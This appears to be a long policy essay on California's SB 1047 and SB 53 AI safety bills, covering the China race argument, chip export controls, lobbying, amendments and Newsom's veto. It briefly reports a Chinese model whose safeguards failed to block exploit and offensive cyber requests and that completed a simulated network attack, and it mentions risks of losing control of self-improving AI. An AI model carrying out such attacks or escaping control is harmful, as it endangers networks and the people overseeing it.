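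China's generative AI rules can delay a product because a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion. But the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they restrict research much less than they restrict chatbots. China has since added rules on labeling AI-generated content and on services that imitate human companions. These newer rules deal mainly with deception and emotional dependence.

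These rules give little attention to the harms the American bills target, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 even though government testers found that its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

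Opponents are right that Chinese developers face no close equivalent of SB 1047, but wrong if they mean that these developers are unregulated. Chun and colleagues describe a system that looks centralized but leaves a lot of room for local innovation and competition between regions. Chinese officials have also announced plans for a broader national AI law, though its future was uncertain in 2024.

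### Do chips matter more than state laws?

The supply of advanced chips probably affects China's position much more than any of the state bills does. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba.

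An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If Tencent's chips were all H200s and ran at 40 percent of their peak, they could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, in roughly three weeks. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, its leading model of late 2025, with about 4×10^24 operations.

No approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore show what the administration was willing to risk, but not that China gained anything from them. They are also hard to reconcile with the administration's warnings that state safety laws would make the United States lose the race.

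In November 2026, however, the Commerce Department placed restrictions on overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, which had used such centers to get around import limits. Data centers already providing this service must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

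A person with knowledge of Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That delay of at least 26 weeks would be almost three times the nine weeks in the table above. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on better American defenses against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Business Times published these accounts without naming the sources, and Moonshot may not lose all its overseas computing.

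The effect would also differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its processors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the defenses against distillation to slow updates to existing models first. He expected the limits on computing to have a major effect on the large training runs behind new models.

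The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who measured the 3 percent gap thought instead that China's progress raised doubts about whether export controls worked, because Chinese researchers had learned to get more out of domestic hardware. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. But export controls can slow a developer down even if some chips get through, and Moonshot's reported expectations suggest that these controls do.

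Someone can consistently oppose state laws and support strict chip controls. But chip sales deserve more attention than state laws from anyone worried mainly about China. A single federal decision on chip sales can change the US lead by months, while SB 53 is unlikely to change it by more than a few weeks.

### Could a safety law protect the lead?

A spy who copied the weights of an unreleased American model could give China the same model immediately. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect covered models with "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", which a16z listed among the bill's burdens. If those protections had stopped a single theft of a leading model, they might have preserved more of the American lead over China than the rest of the bill would have taken away. SB 53 does less to prevent theft because it requires large developers to explain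 how they secure unreleased weights but sets no security standard.

Opponents can reply that a company already has strong reasons to guard a model that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. a16z also warned that competitors or "bad actors" could use public records requests to get confidential details from the reports the bill required developers to file. SB 53 reduces that risk by letting companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

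Security rules can't protect a model whose developer publishes the weights. This is a problem for a16z, which wanted to preserve the American lead over China and also wanted American companies to keep publishing open models. Chinese developers can download those models as easily as American startups can. The best defense of open release is that it keeps programmers around the world using American technology, but that is a different goal from preventing China from getting it.

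Supporters of the bills can also point out that the laws make no exception for foreign companies. A Chinese developer offering a large model in California has the same duties as OpenAI, so in principle a state law could burden Chinese developers as well as American ones.

In practice the burden would be very uneven, because the Chinese models of 2025 used too little computing to reach the legal threshold of 10^26 operations. Kimi K2 Thinking used 4×10^24, about one twenty-fifth of that. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max used about 1.5×10^25, according to an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative. Newer models such as Kimi K3 are bigger and may come closer. But a developer that matches last year's American models with much less computing can stay under the threshold, while its American rivals have to follow the law.

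Enforcement would be hard even against a developer above the threshold. A company with no staff or property in the United States can release its weights online from Beijing and ignore California's attorney general. Americans could legally keep using copies they had downloaded. Alibaba and Tencent would be easier to reach because they do business around the world, but applying the law equally to Chinese and American developers would have little effect on open models from smaller Chinese companies.

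### Is it a race, and what would losing it cost?

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the fear of losing to China is mostly psychological, and that when tests put Chinese models months behind, people point to other supposed Chinese advantages, such as electricity, engineers or data.

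Qian considers these advantages either irrelevant to frontier AI or exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but she argues that the supply of advanced chips is what limits its AI developers. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers also pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. She thinks people confuse the ability of the best models, the resources that go into them and how widely businesses use them, and so treat a Chinese strength in any of these as a reason not to regulate.

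Her case is good for the next few months but weaker over several years. Electricity would matter much more if China learned to make enough good chips, and Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems could sustain long training runs. Opponents of regulation can reasonably worry about what China will have by the end of the decade, but over that period the delay from a disclosure law would matter even less compared with competition over chips and talent.

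Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defends the idea of a race. In an essay quoted by Qian, he wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would "pull ahead". Yet he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a16z's. He wanted stronger efforts to hold China back so that American companies would have time to develop AI more carefully. His company would also profit from weaker Chinese competition. Even by his reasoning, a law that delayed American companies by a few weeks would not put them behind if they had a lead of four months or more.

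The main disagreement is about whether a short lead in AI could become permanent. If AI systems start improving their own successors, the first country to reach that point might stay ahead for good, and even a few weeks' delay could matter. If AI's benefits come mostly from offices, factories and armies learning to use it over many years, a country that gets a new capability two months later loses little. Nobody knows which view is closer to the truth. People who expect AI to improve itself have the most reason to worry about delay, but they also have the most reason to worry about losing control of such a system.

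The last premise, that a shorter lead is worse than the risk the law removes, requires comparing two small changes in probability. Suppose a law raises the chance that China overtakes the United States by *q* and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *p*. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should oppose the law on race grounds only if *q* is larger than *p*. Both numbers are probably small for SB 53, because it lets companies release what they like and so does little to delay them or prevent a catastrophe. Both would have been larger for SB 1047.

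a16z in effect set *p* close to zero. It called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker, usually after the attack. They don't require a developer to find out whether its model would help with one. *q* may not be positive either, because a disaster caused by an American model could lead Congress to restrict AI far more severely than California ever proposed to.

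## What did SB 1047's sponsor give up before the veto?

Between April and August 2024, Wiener cut SB 1047's proposed state agency, its sworn certifications, and its fines for violations that neither caused nor threatened harm. He also narrowed the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He kept the ban on unsafe releases, and an Assembly committee made some of the duties stricter. Newsom then vetoed the bill. His main objection was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, even though the cost threshold exempted most startups.

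### The bill in April 2024

The California Legislature's April 16 text had no cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as smaller models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. As algorithms improved, cheaper and cheaper models would have met that standard. Startups had more reason to worry about this version than about any later one.

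A developer could avoid most of the duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Without the exemption, a developer had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. It also could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of mass harm remained.

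A new Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology would have written guidance that developers covered by the bill had to follow. It would also have charged them fees and collected annual certifications signed under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, even if the violation had hurt no one.

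Developers of open models had further reasons to object. The original developer would have had to guard against harm from altered copies of its model, however heavily someone else had retrained them. The shutdown duty would have covered copies on any computer in the possession of "a person", which could include strangers who had downloaded the model.

Wiener had already started to soften the bill. The April 16 text made it optional for developers to assess a model for the exemption before training, and for the attorney general to sue over a violation. The previous wording had required both.

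### Who campaigned against it?

a16z's website gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer, alongside its claim that the bill would let China take the lead. Chamber of Progress petitioned against the bill with the warning that it would push innovation out of California. Wiener called the statements by a16z and Y Combinator "inaccurate" and "highly inflammatory".

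CalChamber based its objections more closely on the bill's text. It complained that developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training it, but could learn them only by training it. It also objected that developers might be liable for uses of open models that they could not control.

The first prominent objection from Congress came on August 7, in a letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. Like a16z, Lofgren cited Meta's decision to withhold a Llama model from Europe, but she wrote that she supported some of the bill's provisions, according to the copy published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Her main complaint, unlike a16z's, was that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs.

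Wiener answered Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, mostly about deepfakes, disinformation or discrimination, and said some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those too. Lofgren had also complained that the bill was moving quickly. Wiener pointed out that he had published an outline in September 2023, and said he had since made several substantial changes in response to the open-source community.

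### What changed, and when?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, gives the reasons for the June changes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He usually credited "stakeholders" without naming them, so for those changes the table names parties known to have raised the objection. Each change is dated by the first text or announcement that included it.

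| Date in 2024 | Old provision | New provision | Who asked | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 5 | Covers models over 10^26 operations, or with similar performance | Covers models over 10^26 operations that also cost over $100 million to train | Probably open-source developers and startups | Cover only the largest models |
| June 18 | Original developer answers for a copy until someone retrains it with over 25% of the original computing | Cutoff becomes 3×10^25 operations, and whoever reaches it becomes the developer | Assembly privacy committee | Clarify who must comply |
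| June 18 | Shutdown duty may extend to other people's altered copies | Duty applies only to altered copies the developer controls | CalChamber, open-source developers | Let companies publish models |
| August 15 | No minimum cost for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning must cost over $10 million to count | Open-source developers | Protect open-source work |
| August 15 | Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency takes over its main tasks | Anthropic | Avoid rigid guidance and extra bureaucracy |
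| August 15 | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance without that penalty | Y Combinator, a16z | Create no new criminal liability |
| August 15 | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" to prevent harm | CalChamber | Developers cannot foresee every harm |
| August 15 | Attorney general can seek fines for any violation | Fines require harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Avoid premature enforcement |
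| August 15 | Developers and cloud companies must publish uniform prices | No such duty | Startups and larger companies | Avoid unintended consequences |

The final text contains all of these changes, but some were smaller than they sounded, and the bill became stricter in other places.

### Which changes protected startups and open models?

The cost test helped startups most. It replaced a rule that would have covered smaller models if they performed well enough, so a company that found a cheap way to match frontier models would have escaped the bill. The test was in the text by June 5, weeks before Wiener and the investors exchanged letters, so a16z's August letter can't have caused it, although startups and open-source developers had probably been complaining in private for months.

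The fine-tuning rules mattered more to companies like Meta. In April, the bill held the original developer responsible even for a model that someone else had almost completely retrained. The 25 percent rule ended that responsibility once the retraining used a quarter as many operations as the original training, and the committee then replaced the percentage with a fixed number, 3×10^25 operations. For a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the old limit was 2.5×10^25, so the change was small. For a model trained with ten times as many, the fixed number is only about an eighth of the old limit, so responsibility passes much sooner from the original developer to the company doing the retraining.

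The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could vouch for a model after that much retraining. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads. OpenAI had said that its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If computing grows in proportion to the amount of text, retraining GPT-4 with 30 percent of its original computing would take almost 4 trillion tokens, about 20 million times as many as that fine-tuning. Opponents were therefore right that the bill asked developers of open models to do something nobody knew how to do. The committee's remedy was to let the state adjust the threshold from 2027 as evidence came in.

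The $10 million minimum added in August protected people who fine-tune models. Calvin wrote that no agency could change it and that only a company's own fine-tuning would count toward it. The second point matters because a startup that downloads an open model can't know how much retraining others have already done.

The original developer gained less from the August changes. The final text still required it to take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause mass harm. The developer might have been liable if its model had really helped an attacker, but not if the attacker could have done as much damage without it. The changes would have let a developer defend itself by showing that it had behaved sensibly, whereas the earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", had sounded closer to a guarantee. The California Legislature also listed factors for a court to consider, including how a company's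 safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. This comparison would have helped a careful company, though a court might also have excused a weak protocol if the whole industry was careless.

Removing the perjury penalty helped any company the bill covered and addressed Y Combinator's claim about jail. According to Calvin, existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. He also said that both startups and larger companies had objected to the price lists, which had little to do with catastrophic harm.

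The committee agreed with CalChamber that asking developers to judge a model before it existed was confusing, but it responded by removing the exemption that depended on that judgment. Every developer of a covered model then had to write a protocol and assess its risks. The committee also made outside audits mandatory from 2028, which the final text moved up to 2026. Developers had been told to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The committee thought this might only require them to try, so it changed the wording to a plain prohibition.

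The innovation argument therefore plausibly explains the cost test, the fine-tuning rules and the narrower shutdown duty. There is no similar evidence that the race argument shaped the amendments. Calvin wrote that critics wanted to protect California's "competitive AI ecosystem", but he didn't mention China in any of his reasons. Warnings about China may have made legislators more willing to weaken the bill, but no particular amendment addresses them.

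### What did Anthropic want?

On July 23, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the company wanted the bill to hold developers responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. In the letter, Anthropic called this "a deterrence model", under which a company would choose its own precautions and pay heavily if they were poor and a disaster followed.

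Anthropic's reasoning had little in common with a16z's. It thought binding guidance from a new agency was too inflexible for such an early stage of AI development, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). It also warned that the earlier bill could stifle innovation, according to Brice's *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (2024). But its main proposals were about making frontier developers safer, not about keeping startups in California or staying ahead of China. Anthropic would also have had to comply with the law, so it had an interest in fewer rules and a weaker regulator.

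The company got less than the headlines suggested. Wiener eliminated the Frontier Model Division, but the Government Operations Agency inherited the power to adjust the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. The agency's rules for auditors would have been binding, unlike the Division's optional guidance. The Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the agency's regulations, grew from five members to nine.

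The change to the attorney general's powers was also narrower than Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. The article said the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but the final text let the attorney general sue over any violation and ask a court to order the company to stop. The text limited only the large fines, which would have required injury to one person, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, but not a catastrophe.

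At the same time, Wiener removed a limit on court orders. Earlier versions had allowed them only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. The final text applied ordinary California law, which requires a court to find a threat of irreparable injury. The bill therefore still allowed lawsuits before any harm occurred, although Wiener had given up most fines at that stage.

Under the fines that remained in the final text, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing could still have owed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Brice reported penalties of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, but the final text applied those amounts to auditors and companies that rent out computing.

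In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill could "meaningfully improve" society's ability to prevent serious risks. It thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but still disliked the agency's power over audits and what Brice described as expansive reporting requirements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that some such framework was critical, whether or not it was SB 1047.

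### Why did the opposition continue?

Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill on August 15, the day Wiener's amendments were announced. Four days later, in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly published by House Science Committee Democrats, members acknowledged that the changes had added "flexibility and clarity" but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

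Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker who represented San Francisco, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful". She and the other members drew on an op-ed by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, which argued that the bill would hurt small developers already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Brice also noted a possible political motive, since Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and might one day run for it against her daughter.

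OpenAI announced its opposition on August 21, after Wiener had published his amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He argued that only national rules could protect "America's AI edge", and OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation that kept the United States in the lead. OpenAI's letter also raised national security concerns, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

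Like a16z, Kwon moved from claiming that the bill would drive AI developers out of California to claiming that it would hurt the US in its race with China, without explaining how the two were connected. Uniformity is a better argument for federal rules, but uniform rules can be strict or lenient, and a strict federal law would slow OpenAI more than a lenient Californian one.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", and said the company had acknowledged that the bill's core provisions were reasonable and practical. He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue, but again doubted that it would and repeated his comparison with California's privacy law. He said the prediction that companies would leave was a "tired argument".

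His reply identified a weakness in OpenAI's letter but didn't answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. However, under the final text, SB 1047 would not apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time.

No amendment could have satisfied people who objected to any state law, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber asked for a veto on August 22, calling the requirements premature and a duplication of federal efforts.

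TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Google, Meta and a16z also remained critical. Meta had the most understandable reason, because the amendments kept both the release ban and the duty of care for altered copies.

Opposition in the legislature grew as the bill became milder. In May, only one senator voted against it. In late August, the Assembly passed it with 48 votes, according to FastDemocracy, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The changes are unlikely to have lost Wiener those votes, since most of them reduced the burden on companies. The campaign and the letters from Congress are more likely causes. Most legislators still supported the bill, so the decision passed to Newsom.

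### What reasons did Newsom give for the veto?

Newsom (2024) began his veto message by saying that California is home to most of the world's leading AI companies. He credited the state's universities, workforce and "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom". He then wrote that he took seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry".

Newsom used a version of the innovation argument. He warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", and wanted protection that did not unnecessarily hold back the technology. But he said nothing about China, startups, open models or companies leaving the state, which most of the campaign against the bill was about.

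Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

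The complaints that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much are consistent if Newsom wanted to regulate AI by how people use it. The rules would then be strict for a hospital's diagnostic tool and light for a chatbot that suggests recipes, whatever size of model each ran on.

That approach works well for hospitals and employers, who can be told to follow rules, but badly for the harms SB 1047 targeted. The danger is that a terrorist might misuse a general-purpose model, and a terrorist won't comply with rules about use. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, made this point by asking whether the state should regulate Meta or al-Qaeda if al-Qaeda adapted a Meta model for terrorism.

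Newsom also wanted a law that could adapt to new evidence. SB 1047 partly allowed this, because the Government Operations Agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year from 2027 based on scientific research. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million training-cost threshold. Newsom's objection was sound on that point, because the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train.

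Wiener gave up a provision in the April text that would have covered cheaper models if they performed well enough. Startups would have disliked that wider coverage. Astral Codex Ten wrote that the constituency for rejecting the bill because it spared small models was "zero". That is an exaggeration, since people worried about deepfakes or discrimination do care about small models, but the companies that had lobbied Newsom for a veto mostly wanted the bill to cover less.

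In the rest of the message, Newsom agreed with much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also sided with Wiener against OpenAI in rejecting the idea that California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security.

### Was the message the whole explanation?

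On September 17, twelve days before the veto, Newsom said at a conference held by the software company Salesforce that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on the open-source community. Meta, a16z and Li had all made this argument, one of the main innovation arguments against the bill. Newsom left it out of his veto message.

He may have changed his mind about the most important problem, or he may have preferred a reason that didn't sound like a favor to the industry. Either way, the remark is the best evidence that the innovation argument influenced his decision more than the message suggests, though it is not evidence that the race argument did.

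Some supporters blamed the veto on money and connections. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed it to "the deep pocketed tech industry" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, named the investor Ron Conway as the most likely influence. Conway had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's 2021 recall and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. The blog also named Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan.

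This account is plausible but unproven. It shows that Newsom had allies who wanted a veto, but not that they changed his decision. Astral Codex Ten admitted that it didn't fully understand why Conway cared about the bill, and suggested that Conway might simply hold pro-innovation views. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. That fits his stated preference for regulating particular uses, although Astral Codex Ten dismissed the bills as political cover.

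Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill, and described Newsom's veto message as arguing that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Earlier advice might have helped with the cost test or the use of evidence. But extending the bill to smaller models would have revived the startups' strongest objection to it.

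## Why did SB 53 become law a year later?

SB 53 became law mainly because it demanded much less of AI companies than SB 1047, and because Newsom's office helped negotiate its final wording. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but support in the legislature was nearly the same for both bills. The Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval by 30 votes to 9, and SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

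### What did Newsom's experts recommend?

In September 2024, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for a report on how California should govern advanced AI. Li, a Stanford professor, had written an op-ed that helped turn members of Congress against SB 1047. Chayes was a dean at Berkeley, and Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, ran the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. The reviewers of their March 2025 draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had backed SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had warned that it would help foreign open models overtake American ones.

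Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. They took no position on any bill. They recommended that developers publish how they assess risks, test models before release and protect model weights. They also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, a system for reporting incidents, and thresholds that officials could update. They called this approach "trust but verify".

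Bommasani and colleagues took some of their evidence from an index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average score for explaining how they reduced risks was 31 percent. Most of the other evidence was historical. Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while they paid to create public doubt, and oil companies created similar doubt about climate change while their own forecasts were accurate. In 1988, a student's program spread to 5 to 10 percent of computers on the internet within a day, after researchers had warned about weak security for years. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should act early to find out what companies know, and that outsiders should check it.

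These cases show that companies can hide what they know, but they are weak evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Tobacco companies hid a harm that was already happening, while AI developers are estimating harms that mostly haven't happened yet. For evidence about those harms, Bommasani and colleagues relied on recent tests. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagreed about the risks and argued that disclosure would produce better evidence, an argument that someone who doubts the danger could also accept.

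They also denied that California had to choose between safety and innovation. They argued that companies already produced much of the information for their own use, so publishing it would cost little. They drew a comparison with seat belts, which saved thousands of lives a year without making American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones.

Bommasani and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the race with China, writing that safety failures could undermine the credibility of American AI abroad. They expanded their discussion of competitiveness after the March draft but offered no evidence that foreign customers choose AI models for their safety. The popularity of cheap Chinese models suggests that many customers care more about price.

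The report said little about whether developers should pay for harm their models cause. It treated lawsuits mostly as an expensive result of secrecy, which better disclosure would make less common. That let Wiener continue without the liability that companies had fought in 2024. When the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. The Assembly later added the safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that Wiener ended one of his social media messages announcing the amendments with "No liability".

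### What does SB 53 require?

SB 53 has two levels of duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. A company that also has over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities in its models and what it does about them. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

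A large developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for what a framework must promise. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a promise shortly before releasing a model that would have broken it. The public would find out about the change, and SB 53 relies heavily on that disclosure to discourage this.

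Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow and includes theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. A company might therefore not have to tell California that Chinese spies had copied its best model, although it would have its own reasons to call the FBI. This gap is strange given how much opponents talked about China during the debate.

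The law also bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53, but only if those employees' jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not cover a danger that breaks no law. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

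Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but it sets no fine for those that ignore its reporting rules.

CalCompute is meant to give researchers and startups computing power they could not otherwise afford. SB 53 only requires a plan for it. By January 1, 2027, a 14-member group of academics, labor representatives, public advocates and technical experts must propose how to build, run and pay for it, preferably within the University of California. The legislature must provide money before even this planning can begin. State officials estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million, and nobody had an estimate for running the cluster. Transformer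 called the idea uncontroversial but probably unfeasible.

### What survived from SB 1047?

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations | Cost test dropped |
| Company size | No test | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Added |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3×10^25 operations if fine-tuning cost over $10 million | No separate threshold | Dropped |
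| Unsafe releases | Banned | Allowed | Dropped |
| Preventing harm | Duty to take reasonable care | No general duty | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Dropped |
| Security | Protect the model from theft | Explain how the company protects unreleased weights | Weakened |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Same, for large developers | Kept for fewer companies |
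| Report on each new model | Statement of compliance to the state | Public report | Replaced |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Kept, usually slower |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for developers' employees | Protection for employees who handle serious risks | Narrowed |
| Largest fines | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, even without harm | Lowered, but easier to impose |
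| Cloud companies | Check large customers | No duties | Dropped |
| Updating thresholds | State agency can change computing thresholds | Department of Technology advises the legislature | Weakened |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Same | Kept |

Dropping the fine-tuning threshold probably helps startups, because SB 53 applies to developers based on the computing power they have used themselves. This is not certain, because the definition of a frontier model adds together the computing power used for the original training and for later fine-tuning. New York's amended law copied this definition, and Cooley advised companies that substantially modify frontier models to check whether that law covers them.

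Comparing the two bills makes it hard to accept Newsom's veto message as a full account of his views. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, but SB 53 also reserves its main duties for the richest developers of very large models. He wanted a law that could adapt to new evidence, but SB 53 leaves any change of thresholds to the legislature. He also complained that SB 1047 did not distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses of a model, and SB 53 does not do so either.

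One reasonable defense of his change of position is that a poorly chosen threshold matters more when it determines who may release a product than when it determines who must publish a document. But if so, his real objection to SB 1047 was more to what it made companies do than to which models it covered.

### Who asked for the changes in 2025?

SB 53 lost much of its remaining force shortly before it passed. The Assembly Appropriations Committee weakened it on August 29, and a longer set of changes came by September 5, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener's communications director said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Less than two weeks later, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff did not say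 who had asked for which edit. In a committee hearing transcribed by CalMatters, he said he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration".

The late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, most likely because of the innovation argument. Chamber of Progress had complained that an earlier version would burden startups and smaller companies with paperwork and "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad". The higher threshold addressed the complaint about smaller companies, although the group had asked instead for a test based on what models can do and how people use them.

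In the expert report, Bommasani and colleagues accepted that a test of company size could make sense if legislators wanted to protect startups. But they generally advised against such tests because a small company could build a powerful and risky model, and they gave DeepSeek as an example. Under SB 53's revenue test, a small Chinese developer could avoid the duties that the law places on OpenAI, which is awkward for anyone worried about China.

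The removal of outside audits is harder to explain. Starting in 2030, the audits would have checked whether large developers were keeping their safety promises. Without them, Transformer wrote, enforcement was more "trust" than "verify". Removing them also went against the advice of the experts, who had called outside risk assessment essential. Some commenters on the experts' draft had warned that outside evaluators lacked common standards and access to models, but a 2030 start left several years to fix those problems.

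Neither the China argument nor the innovation argument explains the removal of SB 53's audit requirement well. An audit of a large company in 2030 would not have burdened a startup in 2025 or delayed any model then in development. A more ordinary explanation is that large companies didn't want auditors and Wiener wanted a bill that Newsom would sign, but there is no public evidence of who asked for the removal. Later state laws required audits again.

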